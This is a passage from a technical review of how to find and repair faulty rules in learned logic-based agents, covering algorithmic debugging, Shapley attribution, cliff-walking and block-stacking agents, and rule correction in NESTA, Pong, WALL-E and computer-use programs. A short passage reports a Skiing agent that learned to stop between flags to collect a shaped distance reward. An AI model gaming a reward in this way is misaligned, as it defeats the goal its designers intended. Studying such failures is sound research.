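*Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (Insa and Silva, 2011) compared such strategies on the execution trees of 28 programs. It treated each step in turn as the faulty one and averaged the number of questions needed to find it. In the largest tree, with 4,619 steps, divide and query needed about 13 questions on average, while checking the steps one by one needed about 2,300.

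The number of questions needed depends on the shape of the tree. Shapiro's version needed about 24 questions for one program and 7 for another, although the two were almost the same length, at 127 and 128 steps. If a conclusion depends directly on a hundred separate atoms, no question can split them in half, and each "yes" rules out only one atom as the source of the error.

Derivations in ∂ILP are small by comparison. Each rule body has two atoms, so a conclusion reached in four rounds has a derivation of at most 31 atoms, many of which are starting facts. Insa and Silva also let the user weight each step by how likely it is to be faulty, with a weight of 0 for steps that cannot be faulty. These weights would suit a learned program, where a person may trust the background facts completely and an invented predicate hardly at all.

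The number of questions is often less of a problem than their difficulty. Caballero and colleagues mention a debugger that asked a question more than 1,400 lines long when used on a compiler. They also note that algorithmic debugging had still not moved from academia to industry. MacLarty (2005), in *Practical Declarative Debugging of Mercury Programs*, gives three reasons for the limited use: most debuggers supported only part of their programming language, they handled large computations badly, and they did too little to make the questions easier. Learned rules mostly avoid the first two problems, because ∂ILP has a tiny rule language and short derivations, but the questions are still difficult.

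Drabent thinks the main obstacle is that the person has to know exactly what every predicate should mean. For a predicate that inserts a number into a sorted list, the person may be asked whether inserting 2 into the unsorted list [3,1] should give [2,3,1]. That question has no right answer, because nobody intended to use the predicate on unsorted lists. Drabent's remedy is the split specification described earlier. When tracing a wrong conclusion, the person rejects only atoms that the program must not derive, and when tracing a missing one, asks only for atoms that it must derive. He also found it more convenient to let people explore the whole derivation freely, so that they can start with the easy questions and change their minds.

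Invented predicates make the problem worse, since nobody intended anything by them. One way round it is to substitute their definitions. Suppose the car had learned its rule for going in two parts:

```
go      ← green(X), inv1(X)
inv1(X) ← inView(X), inView(X)
```

A person can replace inv1 with its body without deciding what inv1 ought to mean. This gives back go ← green(X), inView(X), which contains only predicates with a known meaning. The combined rule is plainly wrong. This doesn't show which of the two original rules to change, but changing either would work. Substitution helps less with a recursive predicate, because the predicate keeps reappearing in its own definition.

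A single faulty definition can also cause several faulty steps. Cropper and colleagues describe a program that drops the first four elements of a list by using an invented predicate twice, dropping two elements each time. If that predicate dropped only one element, the derivation would contain two errors with one cause. Partly for this reason, most algorithmic debuggers stop at the first faulty step they find and leave the user to correct it and run the program again.

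### When the right conclusion is missing

When the program fails to derive an atom that should be true, there is no derivation to search, so the person has to look at the rules that could have produced the atom. For each rule whose head matches the atom, the person checks whether the body should be true. If none of the bodies should be true, the predicate's definition has a gap. If one should be, the program has also failed to derive at least one atom in that body, and the person repeats the check on that atom.

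The traffic light examples illustrate both outcomes. When red(a) is 0.10, the system fails to conclude stop. The light is in fact red and ahead, so the body of the stop rule should be true, and the search moves on to red(a). No rule defines red, so the error is traced to the perception module. When the light is amber, no stop rule has a body that should be true, so the definition of stop is incomplete.

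This diagnosis is less precise than the one for a wrong conclusion. As Drabent notes, the search identifies the whole definition of a predicate but does not show whether a rule is missing or an existing rule is too narrow. To deal with amber, a person could add a third rule or widen the condition red(X) in the first.

Missing conclusions are also harder to notice, because someone has to compare everything the program derived with what it should have derived. Programs often miss a right answer because they produced a wrong one instead, so *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* recommends building tools for wrong answers first. The same order makes sense for agents. At the first junction, the car failed to stop half the time even though its stop rule was correct, and fixing the rule for going solved both problems.

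Forward chaining adds a complication that the ordinary search does not cover. Caballero and colleagues give this program:

```
p(V) ← q(V)
q(V) ← p(V)
```

Suppose p(a) and q(a) should both be true, but the program can derive each only from the other, so it derives neither. A search for the cause of the missing p(a) leads to q(a), then back to p(a). Neither definition is incomplete on its own, because each would produce its atom if the other atom were present. When a search returns to its starting point, the fault lies in the whole group of predicates, which needs at least one rule or fact that does not depend on the group.

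In ∂ILP, a conclusion may also be missing because forward chaining stopped too soon. If a journey takes five buses and the user allowed four rounds, the program will not find the connection, even if its rules are correct. Running the program for more rounds shows whether this is the cause.

### Sharing the blame among weighted rules

Shapiro assumes that a rule is either in the program or not. In a trained ∂ILP model, every candidate rule has some weight, because softmax never gives exactly 0. A bad candidate with a weight of 0.002 counts as faulty whenever its body is true and its head is false, although it has almost no effect on the agent. The proof still guarantees that a faulty rule exists, but there may be hundreds, so it is more useful to measure how much each one contributed to the wrong action.

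Suppose two rules support the same wrong action, and their contributions, each the rule's weight multiplied by its body, are 0.9 and 0.6. The formula x + y − xy combines them into 0.96. Deleting the weaker rule lowers the valuation only to 0.90, so that rule looks nearly harmless, even though on its own it would still give the wrong action a valuation of 0.6. In plain logic, when either of two rules is enough for a conclusion, deleting just one changes nothing.

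Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory, divide the total more fairly. They average what each rule adds over every order in which someone could add the rules:

| Rule | Adds if first | Adds if second | Shapley value | Drop if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Weaker | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.96 | 0.42 |

The Shapley values add up to the full 0.96, while the drops from single deletions account for less than half of it. However, calculating Shapley values exactly requires the result for every subset of the rules, which means 16,384 subsets for 14 rules and about 7 × 10¹⁹ for 66. For a single wrong action, a person can usually leave out the rules whose weight times body is close to 0.

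In the 2026 workshop paper *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie tried both rule removal and Shapley values on medical data. They trained a neural network to classify breast tumours, fitted a decision tree to imitate the network, and turned the tree into 14 rules. They did the same for diabetes and got 31 rules. These are surrogate rules, so a fault in one need not be a fault in the network.

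The full set of breast cancer rules had an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the network. Alsowail and colleagues then removed each rule, each pair and each group of three in turn, which took 469 experiments. Removing rule 3 reduced accuracy to 0.36, and removing rule 13 reduced it to 0.66. Removing rule 5, 7 or 14 alone raised accuracy slightly, and removing all three raised it to 0.92. Removing any one of eight other rules made almost no difference.

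The gains from removing "harmful" rules are very small. The dataset has 569 cases, and the accuracies are consistent with a test set of 171 of them. If that is right, removing rule 14 corrected a net one diagnosis, removing rule 5 two, and removing rule 7 three. It would also mean that the same patients were used to choose the rules and to score the result, so the 0.92 is probably slightly too high.

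Alsowail and colleagues used Shapley values to cut the breast cancer rules to four, with 92% accuracy, and the diabetes rules to eight, with 73%. The full set of diabetes rules had reached 72% and the network 77%. The four breast cancer rules include rule 10, although removing it alone had made almost no difference. That could be because other rules cover the same patients, as in the example with two rules. Comparing the diabetes rules in the same way is risky because the paper numbers them from 0 to 30 in one place and from 1 to 31 in another.

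These scores measure each rule's influence over a whole dataset, not its responsibility for a particular error. The Shapley ranking averages the size of each rule's effect, regardless of whether the effect was good or bad. Rule 3 ranks far above the others mainly because it correctly classifies so many benign tumours. Someone diagnosing a particular mistake should compute the shares for that case, but still has to judge whether the rule with the largest share should have applied.

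### When the mistake came earlier

Tracing finds the faulty rule only if someone traces the right action. Suppose the car is standing in the middle of the junction, blocking traffic. Its last action was to stop for a red light, and tracing that action leads to a correct rule. The wrong action was driving into the junction a few seconds earlier, so that is the one to trace.

Rewards give little help in finding such a moment. In Jiang and Luo's block tasks, an agent that never reaches the goal loses 0.02 at each of 50 steps, so every failed run ends with the same total of −1, whichever move caused the failure. Training has the same difficulty, because Jiang and Luo's basic policy-gradient method makes actions more likely when good results follow. A pointless early move in a successful run can therefore gain probability along with the useful ones, since the final reward far outweighs the move's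 small penalty, and the bad rule behind it can gain weight.

A better approach is to read the log forwards, stop at the first action that was unacceptable given the state the agent was in, and trace that one. Sometimes nobody can tell by looking whether an action was acceptable. If the environment is a simulation, a person can restore the recorded state, force a different action, let the agent continue and compare the outcomes. This takes many runs from each state, because the agent chooses its later actions at random and a single good or bad outcome could be luck.

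## Two trained agents whose rules show their mistakes

Replaying a recorded state takes a simulator and many runs. A simpler check for a small agent is to predict its performance from its rules and weights, then compare the prediction with how it actually performed. Jiang and Luo published enough to try this for two of their agents, including the learned rules and the return (the total reward in one run) averaged over 500 runs in several environments.

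One agent walks around a cliff and the other stacks blocks. Both do well, but Jiang and Luo themselves point out a fault in each. The cliff-walking agent has a rule that applies in places where it shouldn't, and the block-stacking agent has no rule for the position it starts in.

### Walking around a cliff

The first agent moves on a 5 by 5 grid. It starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the squares between them are a cliff. Reaching the goal adds 1 to the agent's return, falling off the cliff subtracts 1, and every move subtracts 0.02. A run lasts at most 50 moves. The quickest safe route is one square up, four to the right and one down, so the best possible return is 1 − 6 × 0.02 = 0.88.

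The atom current(X,Y) gives the agent's column X and row Y, both counted from 0. The background facts are last(4) and the same zero and succ facts as in the even-number example. Training produced these rules:

```
0.990   right()  ← current(X,Y), succ(Z,Y)
0.561   down()   ← pred(X), last(X)
0.411   down()   ← current(X,Y), last(X)
0.988   pred(X)  ← zero(Y), current(X,Z)
0.653   left()   ← current(X,Y), succ(X,X)
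0.982   up()     ← current(X,Y), zero(Y)
```

In words:

- **right:** go right if the row number comes after some other number, which is true of every row except the bottom one.
- **down:** go down in the last column. Both rules mean this, because pred(X) only means that the agent is in column X. The atom zero(Y) in its definition adds nothing, since there is always a 0 to satisfy it.
- **left:** go left if the column number is its own successor, which never happens.
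- **up:** go up from the bottom row. The agent can only be there at the start, because every other square in that row ends the run.

Softmax has to assign the weight for every action to some rule, even if the agent never needs that action. The rule for left, which looks like nonsense, is a harmless choice because it can't apply.

The fault is in the rule for moving right, which checks the row but ignores the column. The rule still applies when the agent reaches the right-hand wall and should go down, so the agent often walks into the wall and stays where it is.

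### What the wall costs

Jiang and Luo describe this fault without calculating its cost, but their weights are enough to do so. At the wall, above the bottom row, the two competing actions have these valuations:

```
right:  0.990
down:   0.561 × 0.988 + 0.411 = 0.965
```

This calculation adds the contributions of the two down rules because their weights sum to just under 1, which suggests that they are alternatives for the same place in the program. The formula x + y − xy applies only between rules for different places.

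The chance of going down is therefore 0.965 / (0.990 + 0.965), or 49%. Each step down takes 2.03 moves on average, so the agent wastes about one move per step, at a cost of 0.02. From the training start, the whole route takes 1 + 4 + 2.03 = 7.03 moves, for a return of 0.859. The same calculation works for the other tests, in which Jiang and Luo moved the starting point or enlarged the grid without retraining the agent:

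| Test | Steps down at the wall | Best possible | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training start | 1 | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| Top left | 4 | 0.840 | 0.758 | 0.749 |
| Top right | 4 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.809 |
| Centre | 2 | 0.920 | 0.879 | 0.859 |
| 6 by 6 grid | 1 | 0.860 | 0.839 | 0.841 |
| 7 by 7 grid | 1 | 0.840 | 0.819 | 0.824 |

One missing condition in one rule accounts for at least two thirds of the lost reward in every test. The fault is easy to miss in training because the agent takes only one step down at the wall there. From either top corner, it takes four steps down, and the loss is four times as large.

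The predictions rest on two assumptions. One is that an agent is practically certain to take an action with a valuation such as 0.990 when no other action has support. Applied literally, the formula that turns valuations into probabilities would spread the missing 0.010 over all four actions, and about six of the 500 training-start runs would end in the cliff. Even one fall would have raised the standard deviation of the returns to about 0.09, but the reported figure is 0.026, so it seems that no run ended that way. Perhaps unprinted candidates for up and right supply most of the missing weight.

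The other assumption, that no unprinted rule matters, fits the reported returns less well. With 500 runs per test, chance would rarely move an average by more than 0.006, but the returns for top right and centre are 0.029 and 0.020 below the predictions. Jiang and Luo write that the agent has many other definitions with lower weights that "basically will never be activated". The action left is an obvious place to look for exceptions, because its printed rule has a weight of only 0.653, which leaves 0.347 for candidates that the paper doesn't show. If any of them apply near the wall, the agent will sometimes step left and have to come back.

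An agent that walks straight along the top row from the top left corner reaches the top right corner after four moves, so its return should be 0.08 lower than for a start at top right. That would be 0.729, but the reported figure is 0.749. The agent must sometimes take a shorter path, probably by going down before it reaches the wall, and none of the printed rules explains why it would.

### Why the repair needs another predicate

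The rule for right should apply when the agent is above the bottom row and not in the last column. Even without a "not", the rule language can express the second condition, because a column number with a successor can't be the last one:

```
right() ← current(X,Y), succ(Z,Y), succ(X,W)
```

This rule has three atoms in its body, and the agent inherited the limit of exactly two from Evans and Grefenstette. One could keep to two by dropping the condition on the row:

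```
right() ← current(X,Y), succ(X,W)
```

With this version, the agent never walks into the right-hand wall. However, the rule also applies at the start, where the agent would be equally likely to move right or up, and so would fall off the cliff in about half of all runs. The rule that training found is better, because wasting a move is less harmful than falling.

To have both conditions, the program needs an invented predicate for one part of the body:

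```
pred(X) ← current(X,Y), succ(Z,Y)
right() ← pred(X), succ(X,W)
```

Now pred(X) means that the agent is in column X and above the bottom row. These rules appear to fit the templates that Jiang and Luo list. The trained agent already had an invented predicate of the right shape, but its definition was a roundabout equivalent of "in column X". The first down rule would still work with the new definition, since the agent only needs to go down when it is above the bottom row.

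So a better program was probably among the candidates, but training ended on a worse one. Switching programs would have brought little improvement, because the fault lowers the result by only about 0.02 from the training start.

### The same fault in a later agent

In 2023, Beretta, Monica and Bergenti, in *Preliminary Results on a State-Driven Method for Rule Construction*, trained agents on the same grid in a different way. Their method builds candidate rules from the states that can occur in the environment, and a rule body can have any number of atoms. Their best agent had a return of 0.844 in training. These are the rules that matter on its route:

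```
1.00   up()     ← current(X,X), succ(X,Y), zero(X)
1.00   left()   ← current(X,Y), succ(Y,Z), zero(Y)
0.99   right()  ← current(X,Y), succ(Z,Y), succ(Y,M)
1.00   down()   ← current(Y,X), last(Y), succ(Z,Y)
```

Beretta and colleagues singled out the rule for moving left. It applies in the bottom row, so at the start the agent is as likely to walk into the left-hand wall as to move up, which wastes one move on average.

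The rule for right still has the old fault, which the paper doesn't mention. Its extra atom, succ(Y,M), again concerns the row, so the rule still applies at the right-hand wall, where the agent wastes another move. With two wasted moves on top of the necessary six, the return should be 0.84, which agrees with the reported 0.844. With only the fault in left, it would be 0.86. This agent's longer rule body had room for the missing condition, but the method put a different condition there.

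The fault in left arises because an agent trained with this method can't learn that it should never go left. Every candidate rule describes a state that can occur, so the agent can't use an impossible rule for left, as the 2019 agent did. The method also rescales the weights so that at least one rule for each action gets a weight of 1.

The two agents have similar returns, 0.862 and 0.844, but one has a fault that the other lacks. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) points out that agents with equal returns can follow strategies with quite different meanings, and gives this as one reason to describe their behaviour in symbols.

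Beretta and colleagues also report that the 2019 method generates 2,813 candidate rules for the cliff task and takes about ten days to train, while theirs generates 36 and trains in under two hours. When a training run takes ten days, it makes sense to read the rules before retraining.

### Stacking blocks

The second agent starts with four blocks, a to d, lying separately on the floor, and has to build them into one column. The action move(X,Y) puts X on Y. Some of the 25 possible actions, such as moving the floor, change nothing. Three moves are enough, so the best possible return is 0.94. The learned rules are:

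```
0.964   pred1(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), top(Y)
0.970   pred2(X)   ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)
0.923   pred4(X,Y) ← pred2(X), pred1(Y,X)
0.960   pred3(X)   ← on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X)
0.903   move(X,Y)  ← pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y)
```

The predicate pred1(X,Y) is true if X is a block and Y has nothing on top of it. X and Y need not be related, and Jiang and Luo write that "no meaningful interpretation exists". The predicate is still useful because it combines two conditions in a single atom. The definition of pred3 uses it to require that Y is a block and that X has nothing on it.

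The other predicates are easier to put into words. Pred2(X) means that X is on the floor. Pred3(X) means that X is the top of a column at least two blocks high. Pred4(X,Y) means that X stands alone on the floor and Y is some block. The part about Y is redundant, and Jiang and Luo give a shorter definition without it: pred4(X) ← pred2(X), top(X).

Under the rule for move, the agent therefore moves a lone block onto a column at least two blocks high. No such column exists at the start, so the rule doesn't apply and the agent chooses at random. This fault of omission occurs in the first state of every training run.

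The mistake lowers the return surprisingly little. Of the 25 actions, 12 put one of the four blocks on one of the other three, and any of those is a good first move. The other 13 change nothing. The agent needs 25/12 = 2.08 attempts on average to start a column, and from then on the rule applies. If the remaining two moves were certain, the total would be 4.08 moves and the return would be 0.918, compared with the reported 0.910.

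Most of the remaining gap comes from the last move. Multiplying the weights along the derivation gives:

```
pred3(Y):    0.960 × 0.964         = 0.925
pred4(X,Y):  0.923 × 0.970 × 0.964 = 0.863
move(X,Y):   0.903 × 0.925 × 0.863 = 0.721
```

Every rule in the program has a weight above 0.9, but the conclusion's valuation is only 0.721. This does no harm while two blocks stand alone, because there are two good moves and their valuations add up to more than 1. When only one block is left, the agent spreads the remaining 0.279 over all 25 actions, and the right move has a probability of 73%.

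Most of the random moves at that point change nothing. But one puts the top block of the column on the last single block, leaving two columns of two. No block then stands alone, so again no rule applies. Accounting for this lowers the prediction to 0.909.

Jiang and Luo also mention this second gap, and one of their tests should show it directly because it starts from two columns of two. Under the printed rules, the return from that start should be about 0.835, but the paper reports 0.897. The difference is hard to interpret because the paper gives the best possible return as 0.94, which corresponds to three moves, when two moves are enough to finish from that start, for a return of 0.96. The actual test may have started from a different arrangement.

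Results from larger versions of the task provide indirect evidence. With five blocks, the average return is 0.891 and the standard deviation is 0.032. With six and seven blocks, the averages are 0.856 and 0.828, and the standard deviations rise to 0.169 and 0.179. About four unfinished runs in 500 would be enough to cause this increase. An agent with two tall columns and no single blocks could easily run out of time, since it has to move at random until a block stands alone again.

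A rule for the start is hard to write because it needs a negated condition. The agent needs to put one single block on another, but only if there is not yet a column. Without that condition, the new rule would also apply later and could start a second column. The template for this task also had only one place for a move rule, so a second rule could gain weight only if the first lost it.

### A neural network on the same tests

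Jiang and Luo gave the same tasks to a small neural network with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. In training it did slightly better than the rule-based agents. It reached the best possible return in all three block tasks (stacking, unstacking, and putting one particular block on another) and 0.877 out of 0.88 in cliff-walking.

In 15 of the 20 changed environments, however, the network's return was −0.98 with a standard deviation of 0 (not counting a version of the cliff task with wind). Every run in those 15 had timed out. Fifty penalties should come to −1, so the published figures seem to include only 49. A random agent did better than the network in 14 of the 20 environments, while the rule-based agents stayed above 0.74 in all of them.

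Even without rules, some of the network's returns suggest what it was doing. On the 7 by 7 grid it scored −1.122 with hardly any variation, which is almost exactly the return for six moves ending in the cliff. The route it had learned takes six moves (up once, right four times, down once), and on this grid it ends in the cliff because the goal is two columns further along. The 6 by 6 results fit the same explanation if the network fell in 91% of the runs and reached the goal in the rest. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't identify anything inside the network that a person could edit.

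With wind, the comparison comes out differently. In this version the agent has a 10% chance of moving down whatever it does, and Jiang and Luo trained both agents on it afresh:

| Windy cliff-walking | Rule-based agent | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training start | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Top left | 0.726 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Centre | 0.672 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
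| 6 by 6 grid | 0.345 | −1.110 | 0.748 |
| 7 by 7 grid | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

From the three new starting points, the network earned a higher return than the rules, close to the best possible. This is probably because wind makes the bottom rows dangerous, so the network spent more of its training higher up and learned what to do there. On the larger grids it failed as badly as before. The failures in the calm version may therefore be due in large part to training that covered only a few squares, and more varied starting points might have prevented some of them.

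The two kinds of agent also receive different information. On a 6 by 6 grid, the rule-based agent gets the fact last(5), which effectively gives it the wall's position. The network gets only its own coordinates, which don't show that the grid has grown.

Some of the block tests barely tested the rule-based agents. One variation of the stacking task swaps the two blocks on the right while all four are on the floor. The atoms record what each block is on and whether anything is on top of it, which the swap doesn't change, so the agent receives exactly the same input as in training. Its return of 0.913 differs from the 0.910 in training only by chance. The network's input includes the position of every block, so the swap was new to it, and it timed out in every run.

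Part of the rule-based agents' advantage thus comes from describing the world through relations between objects, and a neural network can use such a description too. Zimmer and colleagues discuss one such network, the neural logic machine, which can be applied to any number of objects after training but gives no readable rules. A baseline of that kind would have been fairer and might have narrowed the gap in returns, but it would not have changed what a person could learn from reading the agents' rules.

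### What small worlds can show

Jiang and Luo wrote by hand the code that turns each state into atoms. Their agents are good for studying faulty rules because perception can't cause the mistakes, and anyone can check an atom against the grid. The worlds are also small enough to work out the best possible return exactly. We can therefore calculate that an agent wastes one move per step when a condition is missing and about one move at the start when a rule is missing, and then find both losses in the published results.

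The same simplicity limits how far these results generalize. Readers already know how an agent should walk around a cliff, which makes a wrong condition much easier to spot. The tests also can't measure how often wrong atoms would lead to a wrong diagnosis.

In more complex environments, some actions may not come from rules. *BlendRL* (2024) describes agents for Atari games that combine weighted logic rules with a neural policy and switch between them during play. In one game, the agent uses its rules to collect divers and return to the surface, and its neural policy to line up with enemies and shoot them. If the agent fails to surface in time, a person can look for the rule responsible, but if it shoots badly, the person has only a map of which parts of the screen influenced the neural policy.

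## Correcting a faulty rule and testing the correction

After finding the rule behind a wrong action, a person still has to change the rule and check that the agent improves. Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning*, describe how someone replaced a single learned rule and measured the result. Their agent, NESTA, plays text games in which it puts each object where it belongs.

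### One rule in a tidying game

The game describes each room in English. NESTA's parser turns each sentence into a graph of its meaning, then turns the graph into atoms such as be-located-at(shoe). The game also supplies facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, such as atlocation(milk, fridge), which means that milk belongs in the fridge.

For each action verb, NESTA learns one rule whose body is a weighted "and" of all the predicates it has met. For two atoms with valuations x and y, the calculation is:

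```
value = β − w1 × (1 − x) − w2 × (1 − y)
```

If β and both weights are 1, this is Łukasiewicz's version of "and". Training can drop a condition by lowering its weight to 0. In one training run, the rules for putting an object somewhere were sensible: the agent had to be carrying the object, and the object had to belong there. The rule for taking an object out of a container was faulty:

```
take(X,Y) ← be-located-at(Y)
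```

This rule supports taking any object X out of any container Y in the room. It therefore applies to objects that are already in the right place, so an agent that has just put the milk in the fridge has a reason to take it out again. The correction was:

```
take(X,Y) ← not atlocation(X,Y)
```

Now the agent takes an object only from a place where it doesn't belong. Chaudhury and colleagues tested both versions on the hardest games, where a score of 1 means that everything ended up in its place:

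| Test games | Score before | Score after | Steps before | Steps after | Steps by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects known from training | 0.71 | 0.88 | 46.4 | 42.4 | 15.0 |
| New objects | 0.85 | 1.00 | 37.4 | 19.8 | 17.7 |

These figures come from one poor training run. Uncorrected agents averaged 0.85 on the known objects over five runs, so the corrected agent's 0.88 is only slightly better than average. Retraining with a different random seed might have achieved almost as much. The result for new objects is more convincing, because uncorrected agents averaged between 0.91 and 0.94 on them and needed at least 31 steps.

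Other faults remain, since the agent falls 0.12 short on known objects and takes 42 steps where people need 15. The rule for go may be one of them, because it supports leaving through any exit at any time, even if the room is untidy. But the agent used the same rule with the new objects and did well. Gaps in ConceptNet may be another. If ConceptNet has no entry for where an object belongs, "not atlocation" is true everywhere, and the agent will take the object out of its proper place.

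The person's correction produced a rule that NESTA couldn't have learned with any amount of retraining. Its rule template contains only predicates that occur in the game states, with no negated versions. The weights can't act as a negation either, because the learner requires its "and" to be high when all conditions hold and low when one fails. Raising the truth value of atlocation can therefore never lower that of take.

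An earlier agent, also from IBM, did learn negated conditions. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021) gave the agent 13 facts and the negation of each, 26 inputs in all. In a coin-finding game, it learned to go through an exit that it had neither visited nor originally come from. Giving NESTA negated inputs might have made the manual correction unnecessary.

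### A Pong agent that watched its opponent

Changing a rule may not remove a fault that comes from what the agent can observe. The *Pong* agents mentioned earlier, which follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, are an example. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered this habit by reading an agent's policy (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

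The agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen. Fixed functions calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and a decision tree uses these to choose an action. Each path through the tree works like a rule. In one *Pong* state, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball.

The game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide. To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play.

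To repair the agent, they removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained it without that information. The new agent could play against the invisible opponent. In the ordinary game it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before, a difference well within the variation between runs, so the ordinary score could not have confirmed the repair.

Deleting the faulty branch of the tree and retraining would probably have been less effective than removing the input. As long as the opponent's position is available and predicts the ball so well, training can build another condition from it. Removing the input prevents this, but it also stops the agent from ever using the opponent's position usefully, such as to aim away from it. In *Pong* this did little harm, because steep shots are hard for the opponent to return wherever it stands.

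Delfosse and colleagues also pruned the inputs for other games, keeping those they considered important. This did more damage in *Boxing*, where the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0. *Boxing* was the only game in which they removed the objects' previous positions, so the agent may have been unable to judge movement.

Changing the reward can also replace one fault with another. In *Skiing*, the player must pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed as well, the average score was −6,530, compared with −23,004 without this guidance and about −4,336 for human players.

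### Rules that correct a language model

A person chose the corrections for NESTA and the *Pong* agent. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates this work for an agent based on a large language model. Before the agent acts, the model predicts whether the action will succeed, and learned rules correct its predictions. The main test is Mars, a game similar to *Minecraft* in which familiar facts may no longer hold (cows may shoot arrows, for example).

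The system learns its rules in four steps:

1. It compares the model's predictions with what happened and collects the wrong ones.
2. A language model reads the record and proposes rules, such as "making a tool fails if no table is nearby".
3. The language model translates each rule into a short Python function. Whenever a rule applies, its verdict overrides the prediction, and the agent receives a suggestion such as moving closer to a table.
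4. The system discards any rule that misjudges a recorded action. From the rest, it selects those that together correct the most wrong predictions.

Zhou and colleagues measure progress by the cover rate:

```
cover rate = wrong predictions that the rules correct / all wrong predictions
```

Over five rounds of learning in Mars, the cover rate rose from 0 to 92.3%, and the agent's average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7.

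The cover rate leaves out predictions that were already correct, so it can't show whether a rule makes them wrong. Suppose a model predicts the outcomes of 1,000 actions, getting 900 right and wrongly predicting success for the other 100. The rule "every action fails" would have a perfect cover rate. But if 700 of the 900 correct predictions were predictions of success, the rule would cut overall accuracy from 90% to 30%.

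The fourth step protects against such rules. When Zhou and colleagues skipped it, the reward fell to 1.5, so the agent did worse with unchecked rules than with no rules.

Discarding a rule after a single mistake can eliminate useful rules when outcomes depend partly on chance. In Mars, gathering resources at night often fails because of hostile creatures, but it sometimes works, and one success is enough to disqualify a rule against it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent chance and typically treats such actions as certain to fail.

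One of their published functions also seems to be wrong. The natural-language rule is that placing an object fails if the player lacks the required materials, but the Python version checks whether the player is carrying the object itself. Players in Mars can place a table without crafting it first, so this function would reject every attempt. A test with plenty of wood and no table in the inventory would expose the error. The discard step should also have caught it after the first successful table placement, so the published code may differ from what the agent used.

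Later results for WALL-E are mixed. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OntoAct*, ran it with a newer language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On household tasks it succeeded 96.3% of the time, close to the original 98%. In Mars, the rules no longer helped. The table gives the average score over the seven worlds with altered rules, next to that of ReAct, a language-model agent that learns no rules:

| Experiment | WALL-E | ReAct |
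|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 15.2% | 4.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | 6.5% | 8.0% |

In the second experiment, as well as changing the model, Lee and colleagues gave all the methods that learn from records the same set of exploration records. Even so, a correction that helps one language model evidently may not help another, so it makes sense to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

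### Rewriting a whole program after a failure

WALL-E leaves its model unchanged and adds rules around it. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead let a language model rewrite the agent's program whenever a run fails. These programs carry out recurring computer tasks, using ordinary code for the fixed steps and neural models to find buttons on the screen and check conditions, such as whether a menu is open.

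After each run, one AI judge inspects the final state of the computer, and another looks for the first step that went wrong. If the run failed, an agent continues the task from there to find something that works. A coding model then uses this information to write a new version of the program. In one example, a program had to turn the background of every slide in a presentation blue, but changed only the first slide. The judges reported that the command to select all slides had no effect. The final version edited the presentation file directly and succeeded in all three runs.

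Suh and colleagues compared these programs with ones that they never revised. The figures are the share of tasks that a program solved in all three of its test runs:

| Benchmark and base model | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.8% | 26.0% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 9.5% | 42.6% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 47.1% | 50.4% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 45.2% | 72.0% |

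The unrevised programs drew on several recordings of each task, while the revised ones started from one. The comparison therefore isn't strictly before and after, but the extra recordings favoured the unrevised programs.

The diagnosis is the weaker part of the method. In a small check against human labels, the second judge found the first wrong step in nine of the ten cases where the error was visible on the screen, and in none of the six where it wasn't. The judges also approved only 11% to 40% of the reliable final programs, so the coding model often has to rewrite a program that already works, which costs money and could introduce new errors.

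A repair may also fit only the case that prompted it. To test for this, Suh and colleagues revised programs on variants of a task, with different values or a different starting state, and then ran them on the original task without further changes. Of the 40 programs revised on variants with different values, 55% succeeded in all three runs, as did 60% of the 35 revised on variants with different starting states. Programs that read the values from the user's request transferred much more often than programs that still contained values from training.

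Longer tasks were harder. Of the tasks that take skilled people more than an hour on average, the learned programs solved 16.8% in all three runs, while an agent that planned every step from scratch solved 22.4%. The programs averaged 970 lines, more than anyone would want to check by hand after each revision.

### Edit, delete, add or retrain

For a system like ∂ILP, with a short list of weighted rules, there are four main ways to make a repair.

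Deleting a rule is the simplest correction, and it works well if the rule has no legitimate use. In the traffic-light example, deleting the rule for going left the car with no rule for moving at a green light. Deletion can also increase the weights of other rules if the software applies softmax again to the remaining candidates, because their weights must still add up to 1. If the deleted rule had a weight of 0.95 and an unprinted candidate had 0.02, the unprinted candidate's weight would rise to 0.40, and a rule that nobody has read could start to control the agent. It is safer to set the deleted rule's contribution to zero and leave the other weights unchanged.

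Adding a rule is the natural way to fix an omission, but it can make a good action less likely. If a sound rule gives one action a valuation of 0.9 and a new rule gives another action 0.9 in the same state, the first action's probability drops to about 50%.

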